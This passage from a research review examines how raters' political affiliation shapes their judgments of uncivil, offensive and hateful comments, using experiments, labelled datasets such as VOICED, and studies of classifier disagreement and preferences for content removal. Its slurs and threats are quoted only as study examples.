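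The comparison depends partly on which messages the researchers chose. The worst comments in the Hong Kong experiments were obscene but did not call for violence, while the worst posts that Munzert and colleagues wrote said that members of a group should be killed. A wider range of severity makes the effect of severity larger, so if Liang and Zhang had included death threats, severity would probably have outweighed the target in their experiments too.

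Severity is also different from wording. "They should be killed" contains no profanity or slur, and its hatefulness comes from what it proposes. At the mild end, "Muslims should be banned from coming into our country" is a political position. The 42-point effect is therefore better evidence that people care about what a message advocates or threatens than that they care about rude words. Still, partisans largely agree on which messages are worst, and that matters for a moderator.

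Readers agree most about statements at the extremes. In the American sample, 83% of participants who saw "Women should be killed" found it very or extremely hateful, compared with 2% for "Women are just different from men". The German figures were 87% and 5%. But even a call to violence can divide readers. Only about 60% gave "Women should be punched in the face" one of the top two ratings. Most insults between political opponents are milder, which leaves more room for a reader's politics to affect the judgment.

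Left-wing participants also rated posts about 6 points more hateful overall than right-wing participants did. The difference remained significant when Munzert and colleagues counted only insults and violent statements, which contained no policy to agree or disagree with. Some of the divide may therefore come from different general thresholds for calling a post hateful, rather than from loyalty to one's own side. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* reports that surveys of what people want removed also differ on whether severity or the target's identity matters more.

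### A party label that made little difference

Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025), in *A political spectrograph*, found that naming a speaker's party had almost no effect. They wrote 68 political statements (30 liberal, 30 conservative and 8 centrist), and in May 2024, 508 Americans each read 30 of them. A random part of the sample saw each statement introduced by a phrase such as "A Democrat says", while the rest saw the statements alone. Participants used sliders to rate how liberal or conservative each statement was, how much they agreed with it and how they felt about it.

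People agreed much more with statements from their own side, but the party label changed their answers very little. In a comparison by party, only one difference in agreement or ideological placement was statistically significant. Strong Republicans disagreed somewhat more with liberal statements when they knew a Democrat was speaking. That result did not appear in an earlier sample of 296 people. Sabin-Miller and colleagues had expected that an opposing-party label might make people considerably more hostile to a statement.

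This seems to conflict with the party effect that Vargiu and colleagues found, but participants learned less from the labels in this experiment. Sabin-Miller and colleagues always matched the label to the statement, so liberal opinions came from Democrats and conservative ones from Republicans. The label added little information, because participants could usually tell a statement's side without it, and people of all political views placed the statements in much the same order from liberal to conservative. In the experiment by Vargiu and colleagues, one of the insults was "Idiots, the lot of them!", which has no recognisable side until the reader learns who wrote it. The label revealed both the author's party and the party under attack.

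The studies also measured different outcomes. Sabin-Miller and colleagues asked about agreement and feelings, not whether a statement was offensive or uncivil. A reader can disagree strongly with a statement and still consider it polite, so the survey can't show that the speaker's party has no effect on perceived offence.

This experiment comes closer than the others to testing a reaction to stance itself, because the statements expressed opinions about politics. The slider for feelings ran from "Hatred/Disgust" to "Fervent/Impassioned", and the answers closely followed agreement, though the pattern was slightly weaker. People felt worse about statements from the other side, with or without a label. Some of those reactions might count as offence under a definition based on disgust or discomfort, but not under one based on insults or profanity.

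### Why partisans might judge this way

Liang and Zhang use two psychological theories to explain their results. One is social identity theory, which Tajfel and Turner developed in the 1970s. It holds that people see themselves partly as members of groups and want those groups to look good. Partisans should therefore excuse rude comments from their own camp and object more strongly to attacks on it. The theory can also explain why partisans in Hong Kong rated abuse of their opponents as less uncivil than neutral readers did, since such abuse makes their own camp look better by comparison.

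Motivated reasoning is the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of a conclusion one already wants to reach. Someone whose political side is attacked in a comment has a reason to want it to be unacceptable, and may look harder for something wrong with it. In Liang and Zhang's account, a sense of threat triggers this process. A reader who isn't sure that a comment is uncivil should feel less threatened, so the bias should be weaker when incivility is hard to identify. Research on confirmation bias suggests the opposite, because people find it easiest to interpret evidence in their own favour when it is unclear.

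To compare these predictions, Liang and Zhang asked participants how easy it had been to rate each comment. They converted the answers into an ambiguity score from 1 to 7, where 7 means hardest. The estimated effect of an own-side target fell as ambiguity rose:

effect of an own-side target = 3.46 − 0.72 × ambiguity

The effect was 2.02 points at an ambiguity of 2, 1.30 at 3 and 0.58 at 4. It was not statistically significant at 5 or above, but only 52 participants were in that range. Partisan bias was thus strongest among people who found the comments easy to judge, and Liang and Zhang take this as support for motivated reasoning.

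A simpler explanation is that people who are unsure how to rate a comment may choose the middle of the scale, whichever camp it attacks. This fits the model's predictions for polite comments at an ambiguity of 5, which are 3.97 when the target is the other camp and 3.83 when it is the reader's own, both close to the midpoint of 4. Strong partisans may also find the rating easy because they already know what they think of the camps.

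In a second test, Liang and Zhang compared types of comment. Participants found accusations of lying slightly harder to rate than swearing, with average ambiguity scores of 3.07 and 2.92. In the first experiment, the effect of an own-side target was 0.33 points larger for accusations of lying, so the more ambiguous comments produced more bias. In the second experiment, the difference was only 0.11 points and not statistically significant. The two ways of measuring ambiguity therefore do not consistently support either prediction, and swearing differs from accusations of lying in many ways besides ambiguity.

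Some of the effect may not be bias. Partisans disagree about whether a camp is dishonest, and those who think it is have a reason to find an accusation of dishonesty more acceptable. This could explain why the effect was larger for accusations of lying in the first experiment. It can't explain the whole pattern, because "f**k your mother" is neither true nor false, and its score was still higher when the target was on the rater's own side, by 1.23 points in the first experiment and 1.65 in the second.

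Liang and Zhang acknowledge that they did not measure either mechanism directly. They did ask participants how sad, angry or anxious the comments made them, and found no significant differences between the experimental groups. There is therefore little support in their data for the explanation that people rate attacks more harshly because the attacks upset them. To test social identity theory, researchers could remind some participants of their party loyalty before they rate comments and see whether the bias grows. If motivated reasoning is the cause, partisans should spend longer looking for faults in comments that attack their own side.

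### Attacks on a side and attacks by a side

The experiments vary the target, the speaker or both. The table gives their main results as percentages of the rating scale's full range. On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is six points, so 1.32 points is 22%.

| Experiment | What changed | What participants rated | Partisan difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Zhang, first experiment | target | incivility | 22% |
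| Liang and Zhang, second experiment | target | incivility | 28% |
| Vargiu and colleagues | speaker and target together | incivility | 7% |
| Munzert and colleagues | sender and recipient | hatefulness | 10% |
| Sabin-Miller and colleagues | label for the speaker's party | agreement and feelings | close to zero |

The largest effects come from the experiments that changed only the target. This is weak evidence that readers care more about whom a comment attacks than about who wrote it, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The two Hong Kong experiments took place in a city with severe hostility between its political camps, and the comments named the camp they attacked. In the American conjoint, the candidate's party was only one detail, shown alongside several tweets, a photograph and a description of the campaign.

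The 7% figure from Vargiu and colleagues combines both kinds of effect. If both push in the same direction, the target effect in that experiment was at most about 7% of the scale, far below the 22% and 28% in Hong Kong. Much of the difference must come from the setting and the messages.

To separate the influence of the speaker's side from that of the target's, an experiment needs speakers who attack their own side as well as speakers who attack the other. For example, Democratic readers could judge the same insult to Democrats when it comes from a Democrat and when it comes from a Republican. If they object much less to the Democrat, the speaker's side matters as well as the target's; if they object equally, only the target's side matters. Gubitz's design, which varied both speaker and target, comes closest to this, and its main partisan result concerned the target.

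For automated moderation, the target is the more direct concern because it often appears in the text. A classifier that scores text alone has little chance to learn that raters excuse their allies. But if raters consistently judge insults to one party more harshly than the same insults to the other, the classifier can learn the difference from the party's name.

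## How raters' politics appear in labelled datasets

The experiments used comments that researchers had written to attack one side or the other. Moderators see a wider mix of comments, many of which attack no party. Datasets of real comments can show how much raters' politics matters across that mix, but only if somebody recorded the raters' politics. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, cite a review of 63 offensive-language datasets, only 12 of which gave detailed information about the raters. Datasets can't isolate a cause as an experiment can, but their labels are more like the ones classifiers learn from.

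### The VOICED dataset

Weerasooriya and colleagues built a dataset called VOICED to study how political groups differ in what they find offensive. It contains 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from the American cable news networks CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these, 1,110 are on general topics, 600 contain the word "gun" and 600 contain "abortion". About twenty Americans judged each comment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They rated how offensive they found the comment and how offensive they thought people with other political affiliations would find it.

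In a pilot with 117 raters recruited from the website, 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents, so a majority vote would mostly have reflected Democrats' views. Weerasooriya and colleagues therefore reserved six places per comment for each group and gave the remaining two to whoever came first. The final pool had 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents. Researchers who recruit from the same website without asking about politics could easily get a pool like the pilot's.

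Weerasooriya and colleagues also selected the comments deliberately. They ran nine classifiers on three million comments from the three networks, then drew the general comments in equal parts from those flagged by at most one classifier, by four or five, and by eight or nine. In the full collection, only about 10% of comments had four or five flags, and 0.03% had all nine. VOICED therefore has a far higher share of disputed comments, and of plainly offensive ones, than an ordinary comment section. Its overall level of disagreement is weak evidence of how much people disagree about comments on YouTube as a whole, and weaker evidence for other sites. Comparisons between groups of raters who judged the same comments are more reliable.

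### Agreement between parties and within them

For each comment, Weerasooriya and colleagues took the majority verdict of each political group and compared the groups with Cohen's kappa:

| | General | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and Independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

Even the highest figure, 0.43, is only moderate agreement. But small panels of raters disagree with each other even when all their members belong to the same party, so low agreement between parties does not by itself show that politics divides them. Suppose each Democrat has a 70% chance of calling a certain comment offensive. A panel of seven Democrats then has an 87.4% chance of a majority for "offensive". Two such panels reach the same verdict 0.874² + 0.126² ≈ 78% of the time and disagree the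 other 22%, with no political difference between them. A kappa of 0.34 between Democrats and Republicans would be evidence of a political divide if two panels of Democrats agreed much better than that, but Weerasooriya and colleagues give no kappa for two panels of Democrats.

*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) measures agreement between individual raters with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement between raters from different groups with a related measure. It does this for VOICED and for 5,000 comments from a larger toxicity dataset that Kumar and colleagues had collected from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan.

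| | VOICED: within the group | VOICED: with everyone else | Kumar data: within the group | Kumar data: with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.283 | 0.258 |
| Republicans | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.185 | 0.237 |
| Independents | 0.208 | 0.178 | 0.292 | 0.266 |

In both datasets, Republicans agreed slightly less with each other than with everyone else. Averaged over the three groups, agreement in VOICED was 0.174 within a group and 0.160 across groups, while in the Kumar data both averages were 0.25. Two people from the same party were therefore hardly more likely to agree about a typical comment than two people from different parties, and most of the disagreement came from individual differences unrelated to politics.

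Pandita and colleagues also divided the parties by gender, and the results varied between datasets. In VOICED, the majority verdicts of Democratic women agreed with those of everyone else at only 0.085, by far the lowest figure for any group. In the Kumar data, their figure was 0.334, the second highest of eleven. Because of this variation, a result for one subgroup in one dataset is weak evidence of how that subgroup judges comments in general.

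Raters seem much more deeply divided over the comments on abortion and guns, and Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that the "correct" label on sensitive issues may depend on who is asked. The abortion results partly support this. Independents and Republicans still agreed with each other at 0.36, so their verdicts weren't random, while Democrats agreed with neither group.

The gun results are harder to explain by politics, because no group's verdicts were related to another's. If Democrats and Republicans had each taken offence at the other side's comments, the kappa between them would probably have been clearly negative, and Independents would probably have agreed somewhat with at least one party. Agreement with the classifiers' majority verdict also fell, from 0.23 to 0.07 for Republicans and from 0.17 to −0.02 for Independents. The raters may have judged these comments unreliably, or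 nearly all the verdicts may have been the same, which lowers kappa even if raters seldom disagree.

### Comments that only one party found offensive

Some examples in VOICED suggest that raters objected to a comment's stance or target. Democrats, but not Republicans, found two comments offensive even though neither contained profanity. One dismissed concern about covid as "fear-mongering", and the other described diversity as "Less White people, White shaming". Weerasooriya and colleagues suggest that these comments may have offended Democrats by conflicting with liberal views. That is possible, but neither comment states a position neutrally. The first accuses somebody of spreading fear, and a reader of either party could find the second racist.

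One comment about abortion included the words "Please stop showing planned parenthood ads. I don't agree with abortion." Most raters in one political group found the comment offensive, but the classifiers did not. It insults nobody, so these raters may have been reacting mainly to its stance, although it also told its reader to read the Constitution, which some may have found condescending.

Raters also excused some insults. The classifiers flagged "YOU STUPID DEMS NEED TO LOOK AT WHATS HAPPENING TO EUROPE" and a comment calling Trump a "Dickbag", but raters from one party, presumably the one not under attack, did not find them offensive. Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude from such cases that a comment's topic and target seem to matter more to people than to classifiers, which often rely on profanity. This fits the experiments by Liang and Zhang, in which the target mattered about as much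 as the wording. But a handful of chosen examples can't show how often raters excuse insults.

Wording affected what both parties judged offensive. Republicans found 94% of general comments containing the word "fuck" offensive, and Democrats found 88% offensive. However, Democrats and Republicans each thought that only 23% of the general comments they found offensive should not be allowed on social media, and for Independents the figure was 17%.

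### Predicting what other people find offensive

A moderation team without any Republicans might ask its members to guess what Republicans would find offensive. Weerasooriya and colleagues call this vicarious offence. VOICED also contains each group's own verdicts, so they could check how accurate the predictions were. The table gives their kappas for general comments. Its last column shows how well the predictors would have done by giving their own opinion.

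| Who predicted | Whose reaction | Accuracy of the prediction | Accuracy of the predictors' own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Republicans predicted other groups' verdicts least accurately, and their own verdicts were the hardest for others to predict. Independents predicted Democrats' verdicts with a kappa of 0.46, compared with 0.38 for Republicans. These gaps are fairly small. With 1,110 comments, a kappa of this size has a standard error of about 0.03, so a difference of 0.08 is suggestive, but one of 0.02 is within sampling error.

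The last two columns show that trying to imagine another group's reaction improved accuracy by 0.04 at best and made it slightly worse in two of the six cases. Raters may have started from their own reaction and adjusted it, sometimes in the wrong direction. An early version of ChatGPT did no better when Weerasooriya and colleagues instructed it to predict as a member of one party would, and it agreed more with the classifiers than with people.

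Raters who make the same mistakes agree with each other. Democrats and Independents agreed at 0.49 about what Republicans would find offensive, the highest agreement between any two sets of human verdicts on general comments. But their predictions matched Republicans' own verdicts at only 0.37 and 0.35 respectively. For comments on abortion, Republicans and Independents agreed at 0.57 about what would offend Democrats, but neither group predicted Democrats' verdicts better than chance.

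One explanation is that the predictors shared a stereotype. Pandita and colleagues found that Republicans agreed with each other more when predicting other groups' reactions than when reporting their own. If they had similar ideas of what Democrats are like, their predictions could vary less than their own reactions.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses agreement to check the quality of labels. Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that a team of only Democrats and Independents could give consistent answers about what Republicans find offensive and still be wrong. High agreement shows that raters would probably give similar answers again, but checking whether those answers are correct requires asking the people concerned.

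### Nine classifiers on the same comments

The classifiers also disagreed with each other. Weerasooriya and colleagues trained eight on different public datasets and used a ready-made one, Detoxify, as the ninth. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges. Kappa was 0.27 on comments from CNN, 0.25 on Fox News and 0.22 on MSNBC. On nine other collections, including posts from Twitter, Reddit and the social network Gab, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29.

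Nearly half of the comments were not flagged by any of the nine classifiers. About 17.5% were flagged by only one, so whether a site removed such a comment could depend entirely on which classifier it had installed.

This may have nothing to do with politics. In the eight training datasets, the share of offensive examples ranged from 9% to 83%. A classifier trained mostly on offensive examples will probably flag more comments than one trained on very few. The datasets' creators also defined offence differently, and Weerasooriya and colleagues reduced all the datasets' labels to "offensive" and "not offensive".

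The classifiers' majority verdict on general comments agreed slightly more with Republicans (0.23) than with Democrats (0.19) or Independents (0.17). These differences could be due to chance, though Republicans' stronger reaction to profanity may explain some of them. All three figures are well below the agreement between any two groups of people. The classifiers missed disguised swear words and a contemptuous comment about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender Olympic champion, that all three groups found offensive. These were small models of a type common before 2023, so current language models may not make the same mistakes.

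### Racism, dialect and profanity

Some studies sort comments by what might make them offensive and find that conservatives are more easily offended by some things and less easily by others. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swear words but attacked nobody, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans.

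Most of the prejudiced posts were politely worded, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Conservative raters found these posts less offensive than liberal raters did, with a correlation of −0.37 between conservatism and the average rating. Squaring this correlation shows that political leaning accounts for about 14% of the variation between raters. Agreement with statements that deny racism or express resentment of minorities accounts for about 26%, so political leaning may partly be a proxy for attitudes to race.

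The correlation was reversed for the vulgar posts, with conservatives somewhat more offended by sentences such as "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt". The correlation was 0.17, which accounts for only 3% of the variation in ratings. A traditional outlook, measured by questions about obedience and respect for elders, predicted these ratings better, with a correlation of 0.25. In VOICED, Republicans were also offended by "fuck" more often than Democrats were.

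Conservatives reacted more than liberals to the swearing and less to the prejudice, so neither side was simply more sensitive. A classifier trained only on conservatives' labels might flag more harmless profanity and less polite racism than one trained on liberals' labels. Some of the prejudiced posts also expressed political opinions, such as a complaint that there is no white history month, so agreement with those opinions could explain part of the difference.

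In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings of the prejudiced posts, but political leaning did not significantly predict them. Conservatives gave posts in African American English significantly higher ratings for both offensiveness and racism. In the first study, political leaning had a weak, not quite significant correlation with racism ratings for such posts (0.08) and none with offensiveness ratings. The posts in the second study could contain swear words and slurs, so conservatives may have been reacting partly to vulgarity. Sap and colleagues also identified the dialect with software, which can make mistakes.

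The second study also compared Perspective's scores for the prejudiced posts with raters' judgments of how racist the posts were. The correlation was 0.29 for raters who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call the analysis a pilot. The result doesn't show that Perspective learned its scores from prejudiced raters, because a system that mainly detects rude words could miss polite racism too.

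### Does one side mark more comments as hateful?

In Munzert and colleagues' study, left-wing participants found posts more hateful than right-wing participants did. Other datasets show the opposite. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues recruited 109 American workers on Mechanical Turk to look for misogynistic hate speech in 140 tweets directed at seven public figures. Each worker first sorted 15 tweets into "hate speech" and "not hate speech", then labelled 15 different tweets as one of five types of hate speech or "not hate speech". The researchers, including a legal expert, had labelled 36% of the tweets as hate speech.

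| | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as hate speech, second round | 45.4% | 62.1% | 68.1% |
| Agreement with the experts, first round | 70.3% | 57.5% | 62.6% |
| Agreement with the experts, second round | 68.7% | 52.5% | 53.6% |

In the first round, right-leaning workers marked 41.5% of tweets as hate speech, while left-leaning workers marked 28.9%. This may be because right-leaning workers were more protective of women. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, a patronising belief that women need men's protection, also marked more tweets as hate speech.

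Careless answers could produce much the same result. Someone choosing at random would mark half of the tweets as hate speech in the first round and five-sixths in the second, where five of the six options were types of hate speech. Right-leaning workers came closer to those rates than left-leaning workers did, and agreed less with the experts. Workers in the political centre did no better, which is hard to explain by partisanship. Hettiachchi and colleagues excluded nine workers who failed attention checks, but such checks catch only the most careless. Agreement among all workers was very low, with an alpha of about 0.15 in each round.

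They also interviewed nine other workers, all of whom did this work mainly for money. Most put the instructions ahead of their own opinions because a client can refuse to pay, and one called being subjective "a big no-no". Projects with detailed instructions may therefore record less political disagreement than VOICED, where people were asked for their own reactions.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) also found that raters further to the right marked more posts as hate speech, in a set of 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. The correlation was only 0.14, and six of the 34 raters called themselves conservative or very conservative, so one or two unusually strict people could have produced it. The study's definition of hate speech also covered false statements that damage a person's reputation. Some raters may therefore have used the label for attacks on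 politicians they supported, which would be hard to do under a definition limited to race, religion and similar traits.

Neither side is consistently quicker to call comments hateful. The direction changes with the comments, the definition and probably the care that raters take.

### Separating a group from the people in it

With so few conservatives, Wang and colleagues couldn't easily tell a political difference from a difference between individuals. The same problem affects much larger datasets. Pei and Jurgens collected 13,036 ratings of how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, and reported that Black raters and people over 60 gave higher ratings than others. But those ratings came from only 262 people, who each judged about fifty comments. An unusually strict rater is likely to give high ratings to all fifty, and a model that treats those ratings as independent counts that one person's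 strictness fifty times.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated this analysis, allowing for how strict each rater usually is. The estimate for Black raters hardly changed, from 0.183 to 0.187 points on the five-point scale, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160, so the difference was no longer statistically significant. Every other demographic effect also lost significance. The groups may still differ, but 262 people are too few to establish differences of this size. Pei and Jurgens did not include party in their analysis, but the same caution applies to any claim about Democrats and Republicans that rests on many ratings from few people.

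Maurer and colleagues then analysed four datasets of hateful, offensive or toxic comments. They modelled each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + features of the comment + traits of the rater + combinations of these + the rater's usual strictness + the comment's usual score

Their method pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero, and they counted only effects that clearly survived. In the data from Pei and Jurgens, five of the seven surviving effects were linguistic features of the comments, such as the number of hateful words. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of social media comments, 11 of the 15 surviving effects were linguistic features. No rater trait survived by itself in either dataset.

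This is good evidence that features of the text predict ratings more reliably than a rater's demographic group does, but weaker evidence that wording matters more than politics. Some of the linguistic features count mentions of nationalities or religious and political groups, so they reflect a comment's topic and target as well as its wording. The method could also miss a small effect of ideology.

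Ideology did matter in combination with age in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Older conservatives gave lower hate ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones, so the ideological gap was wider among older raters. If this is true elsewhere, studies that rely on young online workers will underestimate the gap. Most of the raters in VOICED, for example, were between 25 and 34.

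The claim that linguistic features predict ratings more consistently than rater traits holds for only two of the four datasets. In the third, which had raters from several countries, a moral concern for protecting vulnerable people predicted ratings, but no linguistic feature did so by itself. In the fourth, the Kumar data, the only rater characteristics that predicted ratings in all three samples were whether the rater was comfortable seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed. These questions are so close to asking whether the comment is toxic that they explain little.

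### Disagreement that no group can explain

Raters might be divided by a trait that nobody asked them about. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) looked for the most that any such trait could explain. They used a measure of polarisation that is 0 when ratings form a single cluster and 1 when they form two separate clusters of equal size. For comments with only a few raters, they tried every possible group of at least three. For comments with about 70 or more, they tried 1,000 random divisions of the raters, because testing every group would have taken too long. If the ratings remained polarised within every group, no way of dividing those raters, by party or anything else, could fully explain the disagreement.

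Suppose five people rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. No three of them form a single cluster. For example, a group with ratings of 1, 1 and 3 has a gap at 2, and one with ratings of 3, 5 and 5 has a gap at 4. Even if we knew everyone's politics, age and mood perfectly, we couldn't sort them into two groups that each agree.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found many such comments in the Kumar data and in the larger of the two studies by Sap and colleagues, which had only five or six raters for most comments. They found none in two datasets with about 70 or more raters per comment. The main cause seems to be too few raters, though the comments in the datasets with more raters were also less divisive. About 20 raters per comment would be enough for a reasonably reliable estimate, because adding more brought little improvement. VOICED has enough raters per comment overall, but only six or seven from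 each political group.

Polarised ratings in the Kumar data were also tested for links to particular groups of raters. The results for conservatives, independents and liberals were all close to zero and not statistically significant. Those for Black and transgender raters were larger and significant, although very few transgender people took part.

Some disagreement between raters is about where to draw the line between categories. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which raters sorted posts into hateful, offensive and normal. Of all the disagreement, 42.6% was between "hateful" and "offensive", compared with the third expected if it were spread evenly over the three possible pairs. Two raters can both find a post objectionable but label it differently because one reserves "hateful" for worse cases, which need not have anything to do with their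 politics.

### Which comments divide raters by party

Pandita and colleagues found that agreement in VOICED was only about 0.014 higher within parties than across them, so party explains very little of the disagreement about a typical comment. But this average could hide a strong effect on a few comments. The difference would be the same if sharing a party raised agreement by 0.14 on one comment in ten and had no effect on the rest.

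The best evidence of a larger political difference in ratings is for comments about race and abortion. Even on these topics, the difference depends on which comments researchers choose. Political leaning predicted ratings of the five prejudiced posts that Sap and colleagues selected by hand, but not ratings of their larger set. Conservatives are only slightly more offended by profanity that isn't aimed at anyone.

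Liang and Zhang's experiments found large differences over direct attacks on a party, which suggests that such attacks would also produce the largest differences in the datasets. None of these analyses tests this by comparing raters' reactions to attacks on their own side and on the other. Individual comments don't always fit the expected pattern. One VOICED comment printed by Pandita and colleagues, which ends in "Fricking Dems", offended 66% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. Another, which proposed sending Trump and his sons to Iran, offended 83% of raters in each party. These examples prove little by themselves, because each party had so few raters that one person's answer can shift such figures by more than ten percentage points.

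VOICED could provide a much better test. Researchers would have to record whom each of the 2,310 comments attacks, then compare how Democratic and Republican raters judge attacks on each party, allowing for how strict each rater usually is. If the effect in the experiments also occurs with real comments, raters should be harsher on attacks against their own party, even when Democrats and Republicans agree about most other comments.

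## Finding a comment offensive and wanting it removed

Democrats and Republicans in VOICED wanted only about a fifth of the general comments they found offensive removed. A rater who calls a comment offensive is therefore not necessarily asking a moderator to delete it. Whether a comment offends the reader, whether it breaks a site's rules and whether the site should take it down are separate questions, and one person can answer them differently. Suppose a supporter of the carbon tax moderates a forum whose only rule is a ban on swearing:

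| Comment | Offends the moderator? | Breaks the rule? | Should come down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tax the shit out of coal." | no | yes | no |
| "Its supporters should leave the decision to people who can budget." | yes | no | no |
| "Somebody should post its supporters' home addresses." | yes | no | yes |

The moderator would tolerate the swearing because it harms nobody, and the condescension because the forum exists for argument. The moderator thinks the last comment is dangerous, even though it contains no swearing. In most of the experiments where partisans judged the same words differently, they rated how uncivil or hateful a comment was. Experiments on removal have mostly found less favouritism towards people's own side, and a large disagreement about how much to remove.

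### Hate speech that both parties would remove

*Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment with 3,357 Americans in December 2023. Participants imagined running a social media platform, and each read four descriptions of a user's posts. The researchers randomly varied the group under attack (Black people, Jews, Palestinians or White people), the user's party, and whether the user was a private citizen, an elected official or a professor. They also varied the severity of the posts, from criticism through incivility and dehumanising language to incitement. *Democrats and Republicans may agree more on hate speech than you think* (Dolan, 2024) gives as examples a mild post that called a group "stupid" and a severe one that said its members "should all be rounded up and shot in the head".

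Participants decided whether to remove the posts and whether to suspend or ban the account. Members of both parties were more likely to remove attacks on Black people and Jews than attacks on White people, although Solomon and colleagues had expected Republicans to prioritize protecting White people and Democrats to prioritize protecting minorities. Overall, participants removed 60.4% of posts attacking Black people, 58.6% of those attacking Jews, 54.8% of those attacking Palestinians and 54.6% of those attacking White people. Democrats also protected Palestinians more than White people, but Republicans did not.

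Neither party was harsher on posts by members of the other party, and Republicans were no harsher on professors than on private citizens. Both parties removed more posts as the posts became more severe.

The parties disagreed far more about how much to remove. Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to act against most kinds of post, including posts by Democrats and posts attacking White people, so loyalty to their own side can't explain the difference. The gap was smallest, at 4.1 points, for suspending accounts over mere criticism, and largest, at 24.9 points, for removing dehumanising posts.

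This is roughly what one would expect if people rank posts in the same order of severity but set different thresholds for removal. Suppose everyone agrees on the severity of five posts, rated from 1 to 5, and one person removes posts from level 3 upwards while another starts at level 4. They disagree only about the post at level 3.

Some critics regard appeals to free speech as a cover for racism, and Solomon and colleagues cite research finding that more prejudiced people were more likely to invoke free speech in racial disputes. But they conclude that Republicans' reluctance to remove posts is relatively principled, because it extends to posts attacking White people. Even so, a Black user would see more racist posts under the Republicans' standard.

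Participants also predicted what a typical member of each party would do. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on White people and underestimated how often they would remove attacks on Black people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove attacks on White people and Jews, but were fairly accurate about attacks on Black people and Palestinians. Raters in VOICED were also poor at predicting what the other party would find offensive. A moderation team that guesses the views of a party not represented on it could therefore exaggerate how much the parties disagree about which groups to protect.

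### Rude, intolerant and threatening posts

Solomon and colleagues studied attacks on racial and ethnic groups. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) included attacks on political opponents. In the first study, 5,130 Americans judged posts about an LGBTQ person, a billionaire or a truck driver with Christian bumper stickers. In the second, 3,734 judged posts about a Democrat or a Republican. Each participant saw one post, which either was uncivil, intolerant or threatening, expressed opposition without toxic language, or was neutral and mentioned no target.

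Participants chose whether to leave the post alone, add a warning label, show it to fewer people, remove it, or suspend the account. They also ranked the words "civil", "uncivil", "intolerant" and "threatening" by how well each described the post.

Almost everyone recognised the rude posts as rude. In the second study, only 5.3% ranked "civil" first for the uncivil post. But incivility raised the share who wanted any action, even a warning label, by only 21 to 22 percentage points compared with a non-toxic post opposing the same target. Intolerance had about the same effect, while a threat of violence raised the share by 52 points.

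About 59% of participants also thought that "uncivil", "intolerant" or "threatening" described the non-toxic opposition better than "civil" did. This suggests that a post's stance or target is enough to make many people call it intolerant, although Pradel and colleagues do not report whether these were mostly people on the side under attack.

Breaking a platform's rules didn't guarantee support for removal either. In the threatening post, the writer said they would punch people like the target in the face, which Pradel and colleagues note would have violated the rules of both Facebook and Twitter. About 52% of participants wanted the post removed or the account suspended when the target was LGBTQ, compared with only about 14% for the Christian driver.

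Democrats wanted more action than Republicans did, but the size of the gap depended on the target. The table shows by how many percentage points Democrats were more likely to want some action:

| Type of post | LGBTQ target | Christian target |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition without toxic language | 21 | about 0 |
| Uncivil | 25 | 21 |
| Intolerant | 45 | no clear difference |
| Threatening | 36 | 15 (not quite significant) |

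Democrats were at least as protective of the Christian driver as Republicans were, which is further evidence against simple loyalty as the explanation. But a general preference for more moderation can't explain a 45-point gap for one target and no clear gap for the other. Americans may agree about which racial groups to protect, as Solomon and colleagues found, and still disagree about LGBTQ people.

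The 21-point gap is especially relevant to political stance. The non-toxic post said that Hollywood should stop pushing stories about gay couples. It contained no insult or threat, so the parties were probably disagreeing about whether its opinion was acceptable.

Neither Democrats nor Republicans wanted significantly more action when the target belonged to their own party. Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want action, and still 6.3 points more likely when the target was a Republican. Pradel and colleagues did find some favouritism among Democrats towards their own party, mainly when the posts were more toxic.

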